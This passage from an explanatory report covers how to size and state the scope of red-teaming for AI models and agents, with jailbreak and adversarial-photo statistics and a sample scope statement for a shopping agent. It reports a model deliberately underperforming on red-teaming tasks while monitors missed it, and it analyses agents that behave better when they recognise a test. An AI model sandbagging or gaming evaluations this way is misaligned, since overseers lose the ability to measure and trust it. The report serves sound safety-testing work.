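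Counting campaigns instead of prompts gives a small sample. If five independent campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is 45%. But a campaign tests an agent much harder than a single prompt does, so even one failed campaign can be strong evidence.

### Would the attack have worked on an unsafe model?

The strength of that evidence depends on two probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

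(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Kaur expresses the result in bits, where each bit halves the odds. The last column assumes that the tester started with a 50% belief that the model was unsafe:

| q₁ (unsafe model) | q₀ (safe model) | Evidence from one failed campaign | Belief afterwards that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 0 bits | 50% |
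| 99% | 90% | 3.32 bits | 9% |

If an attack succeeds 90% of the time on vulnerable models and 10% of the time on safe ones, one failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would about a failure rate of 0.1%. If the rates are 90% and 85%, even five failed campaigns provide only 2.92 bits of evidence. Interpreting a null result therefore requires more than the attack success rate (ASR) on vulnerable models, because the attack might succeed almost as often on safe ones.

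The first three rows use Kaur's examples, which are illustrations, not measurements. The formula depends on the ratio of the two failure rates, although Kaur describes the evidence as depending on the gap between the two success rates. In the last row, the gap is only nine percentage points, but a failed campaign is still strong evidence because it would happen only 1% of the time against an unsafe model.

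Testers can estimate q₁ with a positive control, by running the same attack on a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often the attack succeeded on them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be safe. If testers can only put an upper limit on q₀, they can use that limit to calculate the minimum evidence that a failed campaign could provide.

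Researchers have built positive controls for PGD and similar attacks on image classifiers. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, planted a weakness and checked whether the attack found it. For each test image, they replaced only the network's final layer, training the new one to separate copies of the image with small changes from copies with changes of exactly ε. Any copy in the second group is a known adversarial input within the permitted limit, so an adequate attack should find one. They also tried random changes to check that guessing wasn't enough to find the weakness.

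Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to 13 published defences, and the designers' own attacks failed it in 11 cases. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks. A failed test doesn't prove that a defence is weak, but it means that the original null result is no reason to trust the defence.

A team testing the shopping agent could run its campaign on a version with a known weakness. The weakness should be about as hard to find as the ones that worry the team, because almost any attack would succeed on an agent with no defences.

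Controls become more important when the attacker is an AI model, because an attacker that holds back can make a vulnerable target look safe. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A positive control would expose a model that always holds back, but might miss one that does so only against certain targets. The success rate on the control also overstates the chance of finding a failure if the target recognises the test and behaves better than usual.

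### Average failure rates and determined attackers

A failure rate averaged over prompts helps predict what happens when ordinary users send similar prompts, but it is the wrong measure of risk from an attacker who searches for the worst prompt. Suppose a harmful request has 100,000 possible wordings, and a model refuses all but one of them. The model's average failure rate is 0.001%, and it has a 99.5% chance of passing a test with 520 random wordings. An attacker who finds the wording that works succeeds every time and can share it with others.

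Real models vary this much from one wording to another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to write jailbreaks. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a small open model, was about one in a million, but for one paraphrase of that request it was 19%.

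Testing a request only once can miss harmful answers, even if the wording stays the same. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, first taking only the model's most likely answer, then sampling 10,000 answers to each request. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.3% to 17.9% on Olmo-3-7B. Some of the increase may come from the judge mistakenly flagging harmless answers, since it had 10,000 chances per request to do so.

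Kaur's calculation for campaigns partly avoids the problem with averages because it treats each whole search for a weakness as one trial. Certified robustness avoids the problem for small changes to an image, but no comparable guarantee covers everything a user might type.

### Effort to first success

When experts fail to break a system, the hours they spent trying can also set a bound on its security. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* proposed treating a security breach like the failure of a machine, so that engineers could measure security much as they measure reliability. The paper described the idea as tentative.

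If attackers succeed at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that they have no success in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives another version of the rule of three:

λ ≈ 3/T

After 500 expert hours without a success, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.006 per hour, or one success per 167 hours. At that rate, ten equally skilled experts each working a 40-hour week would have a 91% chance of breaking the system, so the exercise can't rule out a successful attack by a small team.

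*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for example, describes more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming against filters for harmful requests and answers. No attack obtained answers to all eight target questions with as much detail as an undefended model would give. The same formula gives an upper bound of about one success per 570 hours. The bound applies only to this strict definition of success, under which an attack that obtained six good answers would not count. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an earlier prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack but refused too many harmless requests.

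These bounds assume that the success rate stays constant. It may fall if experts try their best ideas first, or rise if they learn from their failures, as the attackers did in Jain and colleagues' contests. How the hours are divided also matters. Fifty people working ten hours each contribute 500 hours, but none has time to develop an attack that takes 30 hours.

The bounds also assume that future attackers will be no better than the testers. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of testing without such a technique are weak evidence that a system would resist attackers who have it.

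The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. A single time like this gives only a rough estimate of the average. If it was the time to one first success, and successes occur at a constant rate, the 95% range for the average time is 1.6 to 237 hours.

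Effort can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Yet the UK institute had jailbroken GPT-5.6 for hacking before its launch. These results need not conflict, since OpenAI had blocked the reported attacks and the teams may have used different methods and definitions of success. But they are a reason not to assume that skilled experts would also fail against a model that withstood FAR.AI's tests.

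### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

When a model refuses a prompt, its chance of giving a harmful answer may have been one in 100 or one in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to predict failures in much larger sets of prompts, including failures that did not occur in the original test.

Their method relies on a pattern in the riskiest prompts. If p is the probability that a prompt produces the harmful behaviour, they calculate a score

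ψ = −log(−log p)

and find that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it. For example, suppose that the highest probability is one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4 in base 10. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase, the highest probability will be about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000.

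Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 34% were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

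Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled answers and counted those containing a key term. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, and 75% of the time the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed 50%.

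The small and large sets of prompts always came from the same source, and no attacker adapted to the model. The forecasts therefore estimate what would happen if people sent many more prompts of the same kind, but not if someone invented a better attack.

Later methods try to measure small probabilities with fewer samples. Estimating a one-in-100,000 event by plain sampling takes about a million answers, according to Liu and colleagues. Angell and colleagues avoid most of this work with importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and give each harmful answer the weight

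probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

If an answer has a probability of 20% under the altered model and 0.02% under the original, each occurrence counts as 0.001, the ratio of the original probability to the altered one. This method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it requires access to the model's weights and still depends on the judge.

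Angell and colleagues also accurately predicted the highest risk among unseen prompts. But they split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both the test set and the supposedly unseen set. The risk from entirely new requests might be harder to predict.

Liu and colleagues' method, weighted ensemble sampling, works on the unaltered model. It generates many answers at once, pausing at intervals to copy the partial answers that seem more likely to become harmful and drop some of the others. It then adjusts the weight given to each remaining answer so that the estimate is correct on average. Each estimate covers only one fixed prompt, and the best signals for choosing which partial answers to copy come from inside the model.

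Testers without the weights can estimate the probability of rare, extreme answers using a method from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026). The method generates random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme answers, generates similar prompts and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the top 10%, and 30% of the final prompts produce answers that cross the chosen threshold, the estimated probability that a random prompt does so is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the tests measured excessively long or repetitive answers, not dangerous ones. The probabilities also apply only to the artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating them as estimates for real use.

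*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a few tries at each request to predict the success rate after many. It fits a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, to the success rates of different requests. Under this model, the share of requests still unbroken after N tries falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α comes from the fitted curve. α can't be estimated when no attack succeeds, so the method suits tests with at least a few successes.

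Some methods can also estimate a probability of zero for failures that do occur. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several estimation methods on very small models, for events with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for failing inputs often found none and returned zero, while another method tended to overestimate. The best choice depended on how harmful it would be to underestimate the risk. A developer worried about a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

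For ordinary use, developers can replay real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes keeping the earlier part of each conversation, having a new model write the next reply, and checking the replies for misbehaviour. The developer can predict a failure rate before release and compare it with the actual rate afterwards. Eshra and colleagues point out that the simulation becomes imprecise for very rare failures. Agents are the hardest to test this way, because testers may also have to recreate the files, accounts and web pages the agent would have encountered.

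## What does an exercise leave untested, and how should it state its scope?

If a thousand English jailbreak prompts fail against an agent, that is evidence that similar prompts rarely succeed. It gives no information about German prompts or instructions hidden in a web page, which the exercise didn't test. An exercise's coverage is the range of attackers, inputs, harms and operating conditions it gives evidence about. A larger sample makes the estimates within that range more precise but doesn't widen it.

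### How instructions shape what testers find

The instructions testers receive partly determine what an exercise will cover. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and identified 13 ways instructions differ. Some concern the text, such as how narrowly it names a risk, how long it is, and whether it includes examples or defines harm. Others concern the set-up, such as the testers' expertise, pay and time limits, which ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. The review left out purely gradient-based attacks, which have no instructions to compare.

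Feffer and colleagues then tested how much the wording of the instructions matters. They took the instructions from five real exercises, including ones by Anthropic, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and making a particular poison. This produced 45 instruction sets. An attacker model wrote 100 prompts from each set and refined them with PAIR against five open models, for 22,500 attacks in total. The attacker, the method and the judge stayed the same throughout. The researchers removed faulty responses, which left 20,812 results.

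| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Risk named broadly, in between, narrowly | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Without examples, with examples | 14.4%, 21.7% |
| Without a definition of harm, with one | 18.7%, 15.1% |

The effect of an instruction's level of detail varied by type of harm, which the averages don't show. As instructions became narrower, the success rate fell steadily for physical harm (from 14.6% to 12.5%) and autonomy (from 19.2% to 15.3%), but for psychological harm it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and narrower ones about 5%, probably because the model recognised and refused the more explicit requests. Broad instructions may also let the attacker shift to harms that are easier to elicit,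 so a higher success rate doesn't mean they are better for finding the worst harms.

The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker. Each of the five original texts either had them or didn't, so something else in those texts could explain the differences. The attackers were AI models, and people might respond to the same instructions differently. But the main patterns appeared again both when Feffer and colleagues used a leading closed model as the attacker and when they used it as a target.

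Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. Feffer and colleagues therefore conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". If a team finds few harms of some kind, that result reflects its instructions as well as the model. The researchers want testers to publish their instructions, or to describe them along the 13 dimensions if the full text could help attackers. The effects are modest, however. The four properties in the table together explained only about 6% of the variation in outcomes, and adding the kind of harm, the original text and the target raised this to about 10%.

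### The same model in another role

Researchers usually test jailbreaks on a model with its default settings, but a company that builds an agent adds a system prompt that gives the model a role. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested whether jailbreak results still hold after that change. They used PAIR, AutoDAN and Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search to build jailbreak prompts for 50 harmful requests against seven open models in their default state. They then sent the same prompts to the same models with one of five system prompts that described a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted. Without a jailbreak, no model answered any of the harmful requests, whatever its personality.

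With a jailbreak, the personality sometimes changed the success rate by more than 50 percentage points. Random search succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama-2-7B in its default state and on 58% when the system prompt made the model conscientious. AutoDAN's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to as little as 2%. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate. Picking the highest of five results makes some increase likely by chance, so the largest changes are better evidence of an effect than the count of 18.

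No personality was reliably safe or unsafe. On Llama-2-7B, the conscientious prompt raised random search's success rate by 56 percentage points and PAIR's by 4, but did not raise AutoDAN's. Everyday job descriptions also changed success rates. Park and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B with 15 role prompts that users had shared online. Random search succeeded 14% of the time by default, 64% when the model was a philosophy tutor, and 4% when it was a performance engineer. A shop that tests a model without a role prompt and then tells it to be a friendly sales assistant can't assume that the results still apply.

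The model's refusal signals may partly explain this. Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Llama-2-13B's activations from just before it replied, to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. The classifier's average score under each system prompt had a correlation of 0.94 with the success rate. That correlation comes from only six system prompts (the default and the five personalities), and it doesn't prove that the activations caused the failures.

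Park and colleagues propose reporting a measure of stability next to the attack success rate (ASR):

stability = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the ASR across system prompts)

Under random search, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same default attack success rates, 88% and 90%, but stabilities of 0.88 and 0.62. Stability is easy to misread. Vicuna's was the highest, 0.98, because the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time under every prompt. Reporting the lowest and highest success rates would be clearer.

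All seven models are old and small, with 7 to 13 billion weights, so the study doesn't show how large the effect is in current agents. It also left out conversation history and tools. The study didn't adapt its attacks to the new system prompts, so an attacker who tailored a jailbreak to the shopping agent's role might do better than these figures suggest.

### Other differences between the test and real use

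**Safeguards.** A test with the outer filters switched off measures what an attacker could do after getting past them, while a test with the filters on measures how well attacks work against the product as customers use it. The two can give quite different success rates, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6, so a report that gives only one number has to state whether the filters were on.

**Tools and memory.** Leaving out tools can make an attack look more dangerous than it is. AgentHijack's images, for example, got models to write the harmful command far more often than they changed the computer. Leaving out memory can make an attack look less dangerous, because a test that starts every conversation afresh will miss a planted photo that misleads the agent weeks later. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, says the purpose of red-teaming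 is to go beyond model-only tests by imitating real attacks on complete systems.

A model may resist attacks less well in some languages because its refusal training covered them thinly. The judge can also be less reliable in another language, as the search for refusal phrases was in Nguyen and colleagues' translation test. A team that adds a language therefore needs both translated prompts and people who can check the judge in that language.

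### Models that recognise a test

An agent might behave better when it detects signs of a test, such as a shop with three products or an inbox with no history. Suppose it recognises a share r of the tests. If it fails at a rate t in those tests and at a rate p otherwise, testers will measure

(1 − r) × p + r × t

With p = 5%, r = 80% and t = 0, the measured failure rate is 1%, a fifth of the rate in real use. Running more tests of the same kind makes the 1% estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the real rate.

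GPT-6 Astra's underperformance on red-teaming tasks shows that a model can hold back. But it was the attacker in those tasks, so its behaviour doesn't show how often a target model behaves better because it recognises a test.

Testers can make a test harder for the agent to recognise by using realistic websites and email histories. They can also check the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If the tasks are similar, they can also compare the agent's behaviour in the test with records of ordinary use.

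### Changes after the test

A result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. An update can reduce one weakness and increase another, as extra safety training did for Qwen3-4B. Replaying the old attacks after an update will show whether the old failures have returned, but it won't find new ones.

New attacks can also make a result out of date even if the system hasn't changed. NIST says security evaluations need to keep adapting, and calls this a key challenge, because real attackers continually look for new techniques and tailor them to particular targets. Many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025 had passed their designers' own tests. The stated scope of an exercise should therefore include its date as well as the system's version number.

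### What official rules and guidance ask for

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. It requires them to evaluate each model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". *Recital 114* adds that providers should evaluate the model in particular before it first goes on the market, with internal or independent outside testers as appropriate. An annex to the Act requires the technical documentation to include evaluation results, criteria and metrics and, where applicable, a detailed description of any red-teaming.

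The practical detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may follow the Code or demonstrate compliance in another way, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Companies that sign the Code agree, among other things, to:

- match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and give the model the software and tools it is expected to have in use;
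- include open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour;
- minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming;
- give evaluators gradients, activations and the version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate;
- allow enough time, with at least 20 business days given as suitable for most systemic risks;
- use qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

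With gradient access, outside evaluators could run PGD or GCG directly on a closed model instead of relying on attacks that transfer from an open one.

Signatories report the results to the EU's AI Office. They must explain how they ran and scored each evaluation and what access and resources the testers had. They must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for the model's safety would no longer hold. If they deliberately change the model in a way that undermines that case, they must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. They generally have to update the reports for their most capable models every six months.

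Neither Article 55 nor the Code sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of attempts. The Code applies to models, not to the systems that other companies build on them. The model's developer has to consider foreseeable uses with other software, but Article 55 doesn't itself oblige a shop to test an agent it has built on someone else's model.

Guidance from US agencies is voluntary. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft vocabulary of attacks and defences, focused on agents and open for comment until 18 December. It should make reports easier to compare. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments on draft practices meant to make automated tests valid, transparent and reproducible. It says consistent practices are only beginning to emerge.

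NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers accidents during training and testing. Its ten practices include notifying the government and affected parties, and checking containment before letting the agent resume. The incidents it covers are significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take, so a successful prompt injection would not count. Red-teamers may see both kinds of failure in one exercise and should record them separately.

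### Accountability or security theater?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) argues that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk comes close to "security theater", meaning visible precautions that reassure people but do little to protect them. The paper finds significant disagreement about what red-teaming is and what role it can play in regulation, though it accepts that companies may use it effectively in private. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises current practice for concentrating on technical flaws in models, when red-teaming began in military war games as a way to question a whole plan. In that broader kind of exercise, the red team would also question whether the shopping agent should be able to spend money without the user's approval.

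Red-teaming's value as a form of accountability depends on the record it leaves. A company that writes down which version it tested, which failures it found and why it went ahead makes claims others can check. If someone later breaks the agent with an attack the testers skipped, the record will show the omission. The European Commission's code gives outsiders some means of checking. After release, signatories generally have to give some independent evaluators free access to the model, may not retaliate against those who follow the rules, and usually can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

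These protections have gaps. Companies set the criteria for choosing evaluators. They can release a model without independent testing if they search for a qualified evaluator and find none, or if the model counts as similar to one already judged safe. The public sees at most a summary of the report sent to the AI Office. The Code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the law.

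Critics can fairly call red-teaming theater when a company announces only that experts have red-teamed its product, because nobody can tell what the experts tried. That criticism is much weaker when the company publishes the scope of the exercise, even if the exercise is small, because readers can see which risks remain untested.

### A scope statement for the shopping agent

Suppose the company behind the shopping agent commissions two tests. In one, the testers run PGD on a copy of the agent in which an open-weight model replaces the closed one, then try the altered photos on the real agent. In the other, six people spend two weeks trying to jailbreak the real agent. An honest statement of scope could look like this, with invented figures:

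| | Photo test | Jailbreak exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Target | open-weight copy, then agent version 4.1 | agent version 4.1 |
| Version details | closed model of 2 November 2026, system prompt 18 | the same |
| Dates | 9–20 November 2026 | 9–20 November 2026 |
| Attacker's goal | an order for the 90-dollar kettle despite the 40-dollar limit | 40 different false claims to shops; disclosure of a saved card number |
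| Access | weights of the open model; text replies from the real agent | text replies, visible tool calls and a description of the filters |
| Effort | 200 photos, ε = 8/255, 500 steps, five restarts; one try each on the real agent | 240 hours on false claims, 120 hours on the card number |
| Instructions | fixed procedure, published in full | two pages, with examples and a definition of fraud |
| Conditions | simulated shop, English, filters on, no long-term memory | the same, with account suspension switched off |
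| Judge | program that checks the order | program that checks for a sent message or card number; two people who decide whether a message is fraudulent |
| Control | unaltered photos: no wrong orders in 200 tries | weakness planted in a separate version: found after nine hours |
| Result | 124 of 200 on the copy, 6 of 200 on the real agent | 3 of 40 false claims; card number never disclosed |

The company may conclude that version 4.1 can fail in both ways. A seller who has only the open model can make the real agent break the price limit. The measured rate is 3%, with a 95% range of about 1% to 6% for similar photos and pages. For the card number, testers like these would succeed at most about once in 40 hours on average, if successes come at a constant rate.

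**What the company may not conclude.**

- The 62% success rate on the copy is not an estimate for the real agent, and 3% is not a limit on what a seller could achieve with the real weights or a more closely related model.
- Three successes in 40 goals don't mean that 7.5% of dishonest customers would succeed. The testers chose the goals and had far more time than most customers would spend.
- The exercise gives no evidence about prompt injection, because nobody attacked the agent through the text of a web page. This is a serious omission, since injections succeeded far more often than direct attacks in Gray Swan's 2025 competition.
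- The results don't cover other languages, long-term memory or the effect of account suspension. The testers also didn't check whether the agent recognised the simulated shop as a test.
- The developer has since added a filter that blocks the three successful jailbreaks. Nobody has yet tried to get around that filter, so the repaired version may still be vulnerable to small variations of the same attacks.

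The statement expires on 20 May 2027, or earlier if the company changes the model, system prompt, tools, filters or memory, or if someone publishes a relevant new attack.
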